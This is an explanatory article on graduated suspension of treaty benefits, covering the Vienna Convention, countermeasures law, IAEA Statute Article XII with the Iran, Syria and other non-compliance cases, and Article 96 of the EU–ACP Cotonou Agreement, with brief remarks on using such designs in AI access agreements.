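# Graduated Suspension of Treaty Benefits: Precedents, Design and Use in AI Agreements

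## What graduated suspension is and what international law allows

Graduated suspension is the withdrawal of treaty benefits in steps. Many treaties give a state benefits such as aid, technology or lower tariffs in return for keeping commitments. If the state breaks a commitment, its partners withhold some of the benefits, withhold more if the breach continues, and restore them in full once it ends. Governments have built versions of this into nuclear assistance and development aid, and the same design could be used in agreements that trade access to AI systems and computing power for commitments on their use.

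Suppose a treaty gives a state reactor fuel, laboratory equipment, training for its engineers and cheap loans. In return, the state must send its supplier a full inventory of its nuclear material every quarter. One quarter, the inventory arrives six weeks late and omits the material in one building. If the only penalty available is to end the whole arrangement, the supplier will probably do nothing, because that penalty is too severe for such a small breach.

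If the supplier does nothing, though, the state learns that the deadline is not firm, and the supplier may lose a legal right. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 (FCDO, 1980) sets the default rules on broken treaties. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach and by its conduct accepts that the treaty stays in operation can no longer invoke that breach to suspend or end the treaty.

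### The parts of a suspension ladder

A suspension ladder is a sequence of steps, fixed in advance, by which a supplier withdraws benefits in growing portions and later restores them. It gives the supplier options between ignoring a breach and ending the treaty. It has five parts.

1. The trigger is the event that starts the process: a named breach, established by a named body on stated evidence. In the example it might be an inventory more than thirty days late.
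2. Consultation is a period of formal talks with a closing date. The state can explain, dispute or repair the breach before it loses anything. The missing building may be a clerical error.
3. The partial cut withdraws some benefits while the rest of the treaty stays in operation. The supplier might stop new laboratory equipment and leave fuel, training and loans alone.
4. Escalation enlarges the cut on a set date if the breach continues. Loans might stop after three months and fuel after nine.
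5. Restoration returns the benefits when the state meets conditions that the treaty listed beforehand.

Each step of a graduated suspension has its own trigger, time limit, size of cut and condition for reversal, so a government can work out early what it would lose by delaying another quarter. Some benefits can be exempt, so that protected uses such as medical isotopes or reactor safety continue at every step.

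A suspended treaty can resume without being renegotiated, unlike a terminated one. Under Article 72 of the Convention, suspension temporarily frees the parties from performing the treaty towards each other but leaves their other legal relations under it intact. During the suspension, they must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption, so a supplier that pauses fuel deliveries should not scrap the only plant that makes the fuel. Termination, under Article 70, releases the parties from all further performance but preserves the rights they acquired before the treaty ended.

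Expulsion removes one state from a treaty while the others carry on. The Convention has no rule called expulsion, but the other parties to a multilateral treaty can, if they all agree, terminate it between themselves and the defaulting state, with much the same effect. "Sanctions" is a looser term. The International Law Commission's *Countermeasures* (2001), a chapter of the UN expert body's articles on state responsibility, treats the word as imprecise and notes that even the sanctions chapter of the UN Charter uses only the word "measures". The important distinction in designing a ladder is between withholding something the treaty promised, which suspends a benefit, and imposing a burden the treaty never mentioned, such as an asset freeze or an arms embargo, which does not.

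### Suspension under the Vienna Convention

Article 60 applies when the treaty has no rule on breach. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending it "in whole or in part". Partial suspension therefore has a basis in general law, but the breach must be material. A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose.

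The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), the draft on which the Convention was based, gives the reasons for that threshold. Some jurists worried that a state might allege a trivial or even fictitious breach to escape a treaty it had come to regret, and the Commission agreed unanimously that only serious breaches should count. It also rejected the word "fundamental" for such breaches, because states may join a treaty partly because of ancillary provisions that make the central ones work. A duty to report could well be such a provision.

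It is hard to say whether the late inventory is a material breach, and a supplier and its partner could argue about it at length. The Commission wanted to include only serious breaches, but its definition depends on the importance of the provision rather than the severity of the violation. Read literally, it covers a six-week delay under an essential provision but excludes a gross violation of a marginal one.

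Treaties with many parties also raise the question of who may respond to a breach. All the other parties together may suspend or terminate the treaty, but only by unanimous agreement, so a single ally of the defaulting state can block them. A party "specially affected" by the breach may suspend the treaty alone, in its relations with the defaulting state. Any party may also suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one material breach radically changes every party's position. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, because a state cannot rearm against one neighbour while staying disarmed towards the rest. This last rule protects the innocent party adequately, but it is poorly suited to a measured response because it also suspends obligations towards states that have done nothing wrong.

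Under Article 65, a state must notify the other parties in writing of the measure it proposes and its reasons. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency", and may proceed if no party objects. If a party objects, they must seek a settlement by the peaceful means in the UN Charter. If they haven't reached one within twelve months, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. The parties have sixty days to name four conciliators, the conciliators have another sixty to choose a chairman, and the commission then has a year to report. An objector can therefore extend the process to about thirty-one months, and the commission's report is not binding.

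Judges have been strict with states that try to skip the required steps. The leading example is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), over a system of Danube dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build together. Hungary abandoned its share of the work in 1989. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory, and on 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later. Both sides accepted before the Court that the Convention's procedural articles at least generally reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. The Court found the termination premature because building the substitute was lawful and Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river that October, five months after Hungary's notice. Hungary had also weakened its case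 by breaking the treaty first.

The International Court of Justice also found that breaches on both sides did not end the treaty, so a state that overreacts stays bound and becomes liable as well. It further found that the only breach that can justify ending a treaty is a material breach of that treaty. If the supplier's partner broke a different agreement, the supplier cannot terminate this one under Article 60, though the Court accepted that such a breach may justify countermeasures.

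### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law permits as a temporary, proportionate response to another state's wrongful act. The supplier stops delivering fuel in either case, but Article 60 suspends its obligation to deliver, while a countermeasure leaves that obligation in force and excuses the supplier for breaking it. Because a countermeasure does not require a material breach by the other state, a minor one can be enough, so this is probably the supplier's better route for the late inventory.

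The rules come from the Commission's 2001 articles, which are not a treaty, though courts and tribunals rely on them heavily. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) count 154 instances up to January 2010 in which such bodies referred to the articles or their commentaries.

Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only to induce the wrongdoer to stop and make reparation, never to punish, and as far as possible it must choose measures that it can later reverse. Article 50 lists obligations that countermeasures may not affect: the ban on force, fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, and other peremptory norms, from which no state may depart even by agreement. States must also continue to respect dispute settlement procedures and the inviolability of diplomats, so that the two governments can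 still talk and litigate. The commentary in *Countermeasures* cites the UN's committee on economic and social rights, which in 1997 urged governments to distinguish pressure on a ruling elite from suffering among the most vulnerable. Protected uses in a suspension ladder address the same concern.

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. Tribunals have applied this loosely. In a 1978 arbitration over air services, France had refused to let American flights from the west coast change to aircraft of a different size in London, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators weighed the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, and concluded that the response did not appear "clearly disproportionate", though they acknowledged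 that this was "a very approximative appreciation". In the Danube case, Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river failed the test because it had taken sole control of a shared resource. Neither decision provides a numerical test, so one would have to come from another source.

Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the other state to comply, give notice of its decision to take them and offer to negotiate. Article 52 sets no waiting period between these steps, and the state may send the call and the notice together. It can take urgent measures to preserve its rights, such as temporarily freezing assets that might otherwise leave the country, before giving the notice and making the offer. If the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, the countermeasures must stop, unless the wrongdoer is obstructing the case.

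Article 53 requires the injured state to end its countermeasures as soon as the other state has met its obligations. It is less clear whether partial repair entitles that state to partial relief. In a 2008 dispute over beef hormones, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body read the article to mean that countermeasures may continue until the wrongdoer fully complies. On that reading, a state that submits a missing inventory but has not yet paid for the harm it caused would not automatically regain any benefits. It could still argue that the original cut is now disproportionate, but it could not be sure that the argument would succeed.

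The injured state also acts at its own risk, because if it is wrong about the breach, its response is itself a wrongful act. Nor can a state easily justify an act afterwards as a response to a breach. Greece objected to the admission of what is now North Macedonia to NATO, contrary to an accord between the two countries, and later defended the objection as a response to earlier breaches. The International Court of Justice (2011) was not persuaded that the objection had been a response to any breach. Judge Bruno Simma added in a separate opinion that none of the responsible Greek officials had thought of it as one at the time.

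Another limit on countermeasures is that the articles give the right to take them to the injured state. This matters for commitments made in everyone's interest, such as disarmament or the safe handling of dangerous technology. In 2001 the Commission found "no clearly recognized entitlement" for uninjured states to act in the collective interest, and left the question to the future development of the law. Responses by international organisations also fall outside the articles and depend on each organisation's founding treaty.

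### Why parties write their own clauses

None of these rules applies to a benefit that the supplier never promised. Lawyers call withdrawing such a benefit retorsion, meaning conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation. The Commission's examples include the withdrawal of voluntary aid programmes. If the cheap loans in the example were a yearly favour, the supplier could stop them without giving notice, holding talks or showing that the response was proportionate.

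Once a state has promised a benefit in a treaty, stopping it can breach that treaty. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had breached its 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce with Nicaragua by attacking Nicaraguan territory and by declaring a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985. A treaty meant to secure commitments usually has to make firm promises despite this risk, because a state has little reason to accept inspections in return for something its supplier can stop at will. The default rules then apply to those promises.

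Those rules permit a partial cut but give very little guidance on planning one. They do not specify whether equipment or loans should go first, how large the first cut may be, or how long the supplier should wait before a second. They provide for conciliation but no standing judge, so each government decides for itself whether a breach has occurred and is held responsible for its mistakes later, if at all.

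Governments that needed to act quickly under a treaty without a suitable clause have had to find other legal grounds. After Suriname's military rulers cracked down on the opposition in December 1982, the Netherlands suspended a development treaty that entitled Suriname to subsidies. According to *Countermeasures*, the treaty had no suspension clause, and the Dutch government argued that the human rights violations were a fundamental change of circumstances. European Community states used the same argument in 1991 when they immediately suspended trade preferences for Yugoslavia under an agreement that allowed only denunciation on six months' notice. The argument is weak because the Court, in the Danube case, restricted it to exceptional circumstances and rejected it even though both political systems behind the treaty had collapsed.

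The parties can avoid most of this by agreeing beforehand on the consequences of a breach. A treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60, and special rules likewise take precedence over the rules on countermeasures. World Trade Organization members, for instance, have agreed to get authorisation from the organisation's Dispute Settlement Body before they suspend trade concessions. Mbadinga (2002), in *The Non-Execution Clause in the Relationship between the European Union (EU)*, reports the jurist Joe Verhoeven's view that it hardly matters whether a treaty labels a provision essential, as long as the parties wanted its violation to have a particular consequence. A clause can therefore attach a small cut in benefits to a small breach, which Article 60 does not do. It can also bypass the three-month wait, and Mbadinga observes that the urgent procedure in European agreements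 does so. Examples of such clauses are Article XII of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and Article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement between the European Union and African, Caribbean and Pacific states.

The drafters have to state explicitly that a party may suspend part of the treaty. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a right to suspend that comes from the treaty itself applies only to the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. A clause that merely allows a party to "suspend this agreement" would leave the supplier with its original choice between accepting the missing building and suspending the entire fuel contract.

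## The IAEA Statute: from a finding of non-compliance to curtailed assistance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps its member states use nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it for military purposes. Its founding treaty, the Statute of the IAEA, dates from October 1956 and links these two jobs in a bargain much like the one in the reactor fuel example. Under Article XI, a state planning a civil nuclear project can ask the Agency for material, equipment, services and help in finding finance. If the Agency's Board of Governors approves, the state signs an agreement not to use the assistance for any military purpose and to accept safeguards, which are the records, reports and inspections the Agency uses to check compliance. Article XII sets out those safeguards and the consequences of breaking the agreement.

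### The steps in Article XII.C

The process starts with the Agency's inspectors, who account for nuclear material and determine whether the state is complying with its undertaking against military use, the Agency's health and safety measures and any other condition of the agreement. They must report non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, and the Director General must pass the report to the Board. This stage involves no vote, and the Statute makes no exception for minor cases. In *IAEA safeguards*, a paper on what counts as non-compliance, Carlson (2022) notes that in practice the staff have resolved less serious cases of undeclared nuclear material without involving the Board.

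The Board's 35 member governments then decide whether non-compliance has occurred. Each has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting is enough. The quorum is two-thirds, or 24 members, so a finding could pass with 13 votes at a meeting with minimum attendance. The same majority applies to the Board's other decisions under Article XII.C, and no member has a veto. The Board can therefore act more easily than the UN Security Council or the parties to an ordinary treaty, who need unanimity to suspend it together.

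Once the Board finds a state in non-compliance, it "shall" call on the state to remedy the non-compliance "forthwith" and "shall" report the matter to all members of the Agency, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The General Conference, the annual meeting of all the Agency's members, normally approves the Agency's reports to the UN. Article V exempts non-compliance reports from this approval, so a majority friendly to the accused state cannot block them.

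The Board can cut assistance only after that. If the state fails to take "fully corrective action within a reasonable time", the Board may direct the "curtailment or suspension" of assistance from the Agency or a member, call for the return of materials and equipment, or do both. The word "curtailment" allows the Board to reduce assistance without ending it. The article doesn't specify how large the reduction should be, so the Board could stop a single training course or nearly all assistance. Calling for returns goes further than suspension usually does, because it applies to benefits the state already has.

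Article XII.A.7 also lets the Agency suspend or terminate assistance to an individual project, and withdraw the materials and equipment supplied, after non-compliance and a failure to take "requested corrective steps within a reasonable time". It includes termination, which Article XII.C does not, but omits curtailment. It also does not require the Agency to report to the UN first, and the Agency's 1965 safeguards rules, available in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), list the two provisions side by side. A lawyer could therefore argue that the Agency may stop a single project without first reporting to the UN. The argument probably fails in practice, because the Board would have to find non-compliance before acting, and that finding triggers the duty to report.

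Under Article XIX.B, the General Conference may also suspend the privileges and rights of a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it. The Board must first recommend suspension by simple majority, and the Conference must then approve it by two-thirds of the members present and voting, the only supermajority in the sequence. The member's duties continue during the suspension. It could respond by withdrawing from the Agency by written notice under Article XVIII, but its obligations under any project agreement would survive.

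The drafters set an exact trigger only for unpaid contributions. Under Article XIX.A, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the preceding two years, unless the Conference accepts that the cause was beyond the member's control. One Board member did not vote on Iran in September 2026 because it was in arrears, according to diplomats quoted in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Article XII has no comparable threshold for the misuse of nuclear material.

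### Timing, discretion and leverage

Because the Statute does not define a "reasonable time", a state cannot predict when its assistance would be cut. Later agreements made the timing even less clear. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under the model agreement for those safeguards, the Board may report a state when the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, but it must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Carlson reports that the negotiators wanted to protect states from findings over trivial matters. They set no deadline for that opportunity.

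Iran's recent case shows how long the process can take. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards*, 2025). The resolution cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The Board put off deciding "the timing and content" of its report to the UN. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency.

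The Board deferred the report again in September 2025, passed a resolution that November without making it, and deferred it once more in March 2026. In a June 2026 resolution, it regretted that Iran had failed for twelve months to remedy its non-compliance. On 9 September 2026, it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. The Statute sets no waiting period between a finding and the report, but the Board took almost fifteen months.

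France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which drafted the September resolution, accepted that the report was mandatory. In their joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they explained that the Board had wanted to give Iran time to choose a different path, but conceded that this had not improved Iran's cooperation. The effect of the delay is hard to judge because Iran was at war with the United States for part of this period. Iran's ambassador to the Agency argued that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The four governments replied, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the Agency saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. Still,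 other governments could see that even a mandatory step can be delayed by more than a year.

None of the optional steps followed. Neither June resolution cut any assistance, and the sponsors of the September one said it served "one narrow purpose", to make the overdue report. The June 2026 resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), treats Security Council resolution 1737 as binding on Iran again. The snapback in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a rule for restoring all earlier sanctions at once, had brought 1737 back in 2025. But the June 2026 resolution does not mention 1737's limits on technical aid, which had led to the cuts of 2007.

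Article XII.C also requires the Board to make non-compliance public before it withdraws any benefits. In the reactor fuel example, the Board would have to report the late inventory to the Security Council before it could cancel a fellowship. A report exposes a state to possible sanctions and asset freezes, so governments have good reason to avoid a finding when the breach is modest. Carlson argues that because the Board must report non-compliance, the term must mean a material breach, serious enough to bear on international peace. If so, the article keeps the high threshold of Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, and the Board cannot use it to reduce assistance slightly for a minor breach.

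South Korea's case came before the Board in 2004 and Egypt's in 2005–8, both over failures to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered the breaches very serious but did not find either state in non-compliance. Carlson points to problems such as insufficient training and regulators who lacked independence. A modest, reversible cut in assistance might have suited such cases, but Article XII.C has no step for them. Non-compliance also has no accepted definition, so it is difficult for a state in a similar position to predict what the Board will do.

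After the Board reports a state to the Security Council, the Council may do nothing. Russia and China voted against the September 2026 resolution, and either can veto Council action, so the Arms Control Association considers such action unlikely. The Board can curtail assistance without the Council, and Russia and China have only two of the Board's 35 votes. This is probably the best argument for giving a treaty body its own power to cut benefits, although the Board has not yet used that power in Iran's latest case.

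The effect of such a cut depends on how much assistance the state gets from the Agency. The drafters wrote Article XII around Agency projects, and under Article XI the Board must consider whether an applicant is unable to obtain the money, materials and equipment itself. A state that buys its reactors directly from another government may depend very little on these projects. Iran, for example, bought its first power reactor, at Bushehr, from Russia under a billion-dollar contract. The Statute also lets the Board direct a member to cut the assistance it supplies to another state, but the supplier would have to comply.

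Over time, Article XII came to cover more kinds of breach, but the benefits a state could lose did not grow to match. The 1965 rules allow its measures after non-compliance with any safeguards agreement, whether or not the Agency supplied anything, and Carlson reports that the negotiators of the NPT model agreement assumed the Agency's statutory rights would apply there too. The benefits at stake for a state that hid an entire enrichment plant could therefore be only some training places and laboratory equipment.

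### Seven findings and what followed

Carlson lists six states that the Board found in non-compliance up to 2022. In June 2025 the Board made a second finding against Iran. For the first Iranian case, Carlson gives the year of the report to the Council. According to the Board resolutions listed in a filing at the International Court of Justice (2019), the Board made that finding on 24 September 2005 and decided on 4 February 2006 to report the case.

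There is less evidence about cuts in assistance. According to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007), only North Korea and Iraq had previously lost nuclear aid over suspected attempts to make bombs. The article does not give the legal basis for either cut, so it does not show whether the Board was acting under Article XII.C.

| Finding | Did a cut in Agency assistance follow? |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Iraq lost its aid; legal basis unclear |
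| Romania, 1992 | None, by DW's count |
| North Korea, 1993 | North Korea lost its aid; legal basis unclear |
| Libya, 2004 | None by March 2007, by DW's count |
| Iran, 2005 | Yes, in March 2007, to carry out Security Council resolution 1737 |
| Syria, 2011 | Unclear |
| Iran, 2025 | None in the Board's resolutions of June 2025, June 2026 and September 2026 |

A finding of non-compliance is thus a poor guide to whether the Agency will cut assistance. The Agency has also cut assistance over other kinds of conduct, as when it suspended technical assistance to Israel in 1981 after Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran responds to sanctions threat*.

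Syria's case also shows how long a finding can last. Israel bombed a site in Deir al-Zor in 2007, saying it held a nearly finished secret reactor, and Syria did not answer the Agency's questions about it. The Board found Syria in breach in 2011. *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that the authorities that replaced Bashar al-Assad's government in 2024 promised to help clear the matter up, and that the Agency then resolved all its outstanding questions. After inspectors had visited two sites in Syria, the Board closed the case by consensus on 9 September 2026, the same day it reported Iran (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). The change of government seems to have mattered far more than any pressure from the Agency. Article XII.C has no procedure for closing a case or restoring assistance, so the Board had to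 end the finding by a resolution of its own.

### How the Agency sorted Iran's projects in 2007

The 2007 cut to Iran's assistance began in the Security Council. On 23 December 2006 the Council adopted resolution 1737, which required Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing and restricted trade in related goods. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, material for bombs. The resolution also limited Iran's access to the Agency's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice. The Agency could continue cooperating with Iran only for food, agricultural, medical, safety or other humanitarian purposes, or where certain items for light-water reactors made it necessary. It could not provide any cooperation related to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water, whatever the purpose.

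The Agency's staff, the Secretariat, had to decide how to apply that paragraph to 55 projects. National projects were for Iran alone, while Iran shared the regional and interregional ones with other countries. The Secretariat issued its report, *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, GOV/2007/7), on 9 February 2007.

| Decision | National | Regional | Interregional | Total |
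|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could proceed | 11 | 20 | 2 | 33 |
| Screened activity by activity | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Stopped | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 34 | 6 | 55 |

In a shared project, the staff could exclude Iran without stopping the work for everyone else. The screened projects were closed to Iran by default. Iran had to request specific assistance, and the staff would then check whether that activity served a permitted purpose. UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* counted both the screened and the stopped projects, for a total of 22 suspensions, while DW counted only the 10 stopped ones. These figures count small and large projects equally, so they don't show what share of the aid Iran lost.

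The annex gives a reason for each decision. The staff allowed a project to prepare radioactive treatments for cancer because it was "entirely for medical purpose". They also allowed a study on using radiation to treat municipal wastewater and sludge, a problem in cities like Tehran, because cleaner water would reduce infectious disease. They stopped a project that used radiation to strengthen the insulation on cables and wires because its purpose was industrial. The wastewater and cable projects relied on similar technology, but the staff decided them differently because of their purposes. Sorting AI services by purpose would raise the same kind of difficulty, since similar technology can serve both permitted and prohibited uses.

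The distinction was equally fine for nuclear power. The IAEA could keep advising the owner of the Bushehr plant on starting and running it safely, but could not continue a project to strengthen the owner's ability to build up nuclear power in future. The staff judged two regional projects on the safety of nuclear installations to be entirely about safety, but these still went into the screened group so that Iran would get no help with heavy-water plants.

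To make such decisions, the staff had to define the protected uses. They took "safety" to mean work that may directly protect people and the environment from radiation, including the safety of reactors, waste and transport. They allowed nuclear security work, such as preventing the theft of radioactive material, to the extent that it offered the same protection. "Other humanitarian purposes" covered activities directly related to basic human needs and welfare.

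The test was whether a project served a permitted purpose, so even a harmless project could fail. The staff stopped several projects because they were essentially managerial or strategic, including one to help countries design better requests for technical cooperation. The cable project also fell outside the list of permitted purposes. Such a list is easier to apply than a judgement about risk, but it may cut some assistance that has no connection with the breach.

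The Agency began withholding assistance before the Board made its decision. On 27 December 2006, four days after the Council's vote, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei wrote to the Board's chairman, promising that until the Board decided, the Agency would limit its cooperation to activities that appeared at first sight to be within the resolution. By February the staff had put on hold all ten projects they proposed to stop. They had also held back three fellowships, one person's place on a training course, and the procurement of fifteen items and shipments. Most of these belonged to projects that would later face screening, so the staff could stop a doubtful delivery without closing the whole project.

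These provisional holds prevented deliveries that the Board might soon have forbidden, and they were easy to reverse if it disagreed. They also affected third parties to whom the Agency had obligations under the held projects, and the staff undertook to handle those obligations under the terms of each contract. The Board approved the sorting by consensus on 8 March 2007, ten weeks after ElBaradei's letter. DW reported that developing countries worried about a precedent for politically motivated cuts to their own projects, but supported ElBaradei's recommendation. The *EU Statement on IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei's Report on Technical Cooperation* (2007) asked the staff to update the Board at every meeting while the resolution's restrictions remained in force.

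The case is a useful model for sorting benefits, but it was not an independent use of Article XII.C. The legal reasoning in GOV/2007/7 starts from the UN Charter, which requires UN members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including through the international agencies they belong to. The staff asked the Board to take note of resolution 1737 and agree with their reading of what it required. The Board did not have to decide whether a "reasonable time" had passed since its 2005 finding or how large a cut that finding justified. The Council had already chosen which purposes to protect. According to DW, Iran could get the cuts reversed by complying with the resolution. Compliance would have required suspending enrichment, a much larger concession than correcting its safeguards failures.

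In November 2006, before the Council acted, the Agency also refused a more sensitive request from Iran, for technical help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak. Western governments feared the reactor could provide plutonium for weapons. The Agency did not need a power of suspension to refuse, because under Article XI the Board decides whether to approve each new project.

Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, dismissed the cuts in March 2007. "None of these projects are related to the enrichment program," he told reporters, adding that enrichment would continue as planned under the Agency's safeguards and that Iran would keep working with the Agency. The annex largely supports his claim about the projects, since none of the ten stopped projects had a stated objective involving enrichment. Iran could therefore lose all ten without slowing the enrichment that the Council wanted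 it to suspend. The Council later passed further resolutions imposing sanctions on Iran.

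## Article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement: consultations before any cut

Unlike the IAEA Statute, the Cotonou Agreement normally requires formal talks before a cut in assistance. Its parties do not have to involve the United Nations.

The Cotonou Agreement governed relations between the European Union (EU) and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states, many of them former European colonies. The two sides signed it in Cotonou, Benin, on 23 June 2000 to replace the Lomé Conventions, an earlier series of treaties. It gave ACP states development aid and trade preferences. Much of the aid came from the European Development Fund (EDF), and the EU set up a new, numbered EDF every few years. For each new fund, the EU notified a country of its allocation and then signed a national spending programme with its government. The EU could therefore put pressure on a government by delaying the next notification,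 without cancelling any existing project.

Article 9 of the agreement makes respect for human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law "essential elements" of the partnership. The wording echoes the Vienna Convention's definition of a material breach. Without the "essential" label, it would be hard to prove that a military coup defeats the purpose of a treaty largely about aid and trade. Good governance has the lesser status of a "fundamental element", and Article 97 deals separately with serious corruption.

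### From dialogue to appropriate measures

Article 96 sets out what a party may do when another party violates an essential element of the agreement. The 2005 revision, available in the Council of the European Union's *Article 96*, first requires the parties to exhaust all options for political dialogue under Article 8, the agreement's channel for regular talks. If that fails, the complaining party must send the information needed for a thorough examination to the other side and to the Council of Ministers, a joint body of EU and ACP governments. It then invites the other side to consultations on how to remedy the violation. These must begin within 30 days of the invitation and may last no more than 120 days.

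If the talks produce no solution acceptable to both sides, or the accused state refuses to attend, the complaining party may take "appropriate measures". These measures must comply with international law and be proportional to the violation. The party must give priority to those that "least disrupt" the agreement, and must revoke them as soon as the reasons for them no longer exist.

The article describes suspension as "a measure of last resort", but does not specify whether this means only suspending the whole agreement or also pausing a single road project. It also lists no intermediate measures. The parties are therefore meant to start with the mildest measure, but the article does not identify it.

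Under Annex VII, which the parties added to the *Cotonou Agreement* (2000) in the same revision, the early dialogue must be systematic and formal, and the two sides may agree on benchmarks, meaning intermediate targets with dates. They should use the 30 days after an invitation to prepare, and should try to send representatives of equal rank. A party may skip the intensified dialogue if the other has persistently broken commitments from earlier talks or does not engage in good faith. Each party judges this for itself, so a government in a hurry could probably find a reason to go straight to consultations.

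A party can also act before any talks in cases of "special urgency", which the article defines as exceptional cases of "particularly serious and flagrant violation" that require an immediate reaction. The party must notify the other side of its measures at once, and the other side can then ask for consultations. According to Mbadinga, ACP countries thought this route went against the equality of the partners.

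Earlier versions of the clause allowed much less time. Mbadinga gives the limits for the Lomé clause, and Portela's *Aid Suspensions as Coercive Tools?* (2007) gives those for the original Cotonou text.

| Version | Talks begin within | Talks last at most |
|---|---|---|
| Lomé IV, as revised in 1995 | 15 days | 30 days, as a rule |
| Cotonou, 2000 | 15 days | 60 days |
| Cotonou, as revised in 2005 | 30 days | 120 days |

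The consultation phase can take up to 150 days under the revised text, compared with 75 before. Both limits are much shorter than the thirty-one months for which an objecting party can prolong the Vienna Convention's procedure.

The EU exceeded the 60-day limit in all three cases. The procedure took 125 days with Haiti, 165 with the Central African Republic and 215 with Togo, counted from the first meeting to the decision that closed it. Mbadinga notes that the parties could extend the talks by agreement, and the Central African consultations included an agreed three-month period of monitoring. The revised article seems stricter, since the dialogue may "in no case" exceed 120 days. All three procedures would have exceeded that limit too if the monitoring after the formal talks counted towards it.

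### How the EU voted

On the EU side, the Council of the European Union, where the member governments vote, decided whether to act. According to Mbadinga, the rules it adopted in 1999 for the Lomé clause required a qualified majority (a weighted majority of the member governments) to invite an ACP state to consultations or to suspend part of the convention, and unanimity to suspend all of it. The Council also had to review its measures at least every six months. Portela reports the same voting rule for partial and total suspension under Cotonou.

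The rule made partial cuts easier to adopt. Suppose the army seizes power in a country whose former colonial ruler is an EU member and wants to keep helping it. That member can block a full suspension alone, but it needs allies to block a partial one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the measures, so it has good reason to propose a partial cut that will pass. The ACP government cannot count on one supportive member to protect all its aid, but it can discount the threat of a full suspension, since that member can block it.

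It is hard to tell how much the voting rule mattered. Portela lists seven suspensions between 2000 and 2007, of which five were partial and two almost total. That is consistent with the rule, but the EU also wanted to spare the population, which would have led to partial cuts under any voting rule.

The boundary between full and partial suspension was also unclear. Portela counts Haiti's suspension as almost total, while the Council described Haiti's aid as "partially suspended" in its decisions. If a cut that stops nearly all new money counts as partial, a qualified majority can impose an almost full suspension.

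Consultations also depended on the Council's vote to invite the state. In 2004 the Commission proposed consultations with Ivory Coast over human rights violations during its internal conflict, but the Council refused because it thought the threat of civil war would make consultations ineffective. Portela suggests that governments agree more easily about coups than about human rights violations, which are harder to document and easier for the accused state to deny. She found no case in which such violations alone had led to consultations.

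### What the EU cut and what it spared

A suspension usually stopped new money for the government. Portela reports that it affected budget support and projects that had not yet begun, mostly infrastructure, while projects already under way continued. Often the EU did not notify the country of its allocation from the next EDF. Humanitarian aid was exempt. Aid delivered directly to the population through non-governmental organisations, such as health and education programmes, often continued, as did regional projects that the country shared with its neighbours.

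Like the Agency's staff in Iran's case, the EU in effect had a list of protected uses. It also redirected funds from the government's budget to projects that helped people directly, so the country still received the money but the government lost control of it.

The cuts applied only to aid from the EU's common funds. Member states could continue their own aid programmes, and some did, so a government with a generous bilateral donor might lose much less than the EU's decision suggested.

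The EU could also divide an allocation and attach a condition to each part. *An ACP Perspective and Overview of Article 96 Cases* (Bradley, 2005) reports that the EU split Liberia's programme under the eighth EDF into two instalments. It would release the first if Liberia made progress in restoring democratic structures and the second if Liberia held free elections in 2003, so the country could receive some of the money before meeting every condition.

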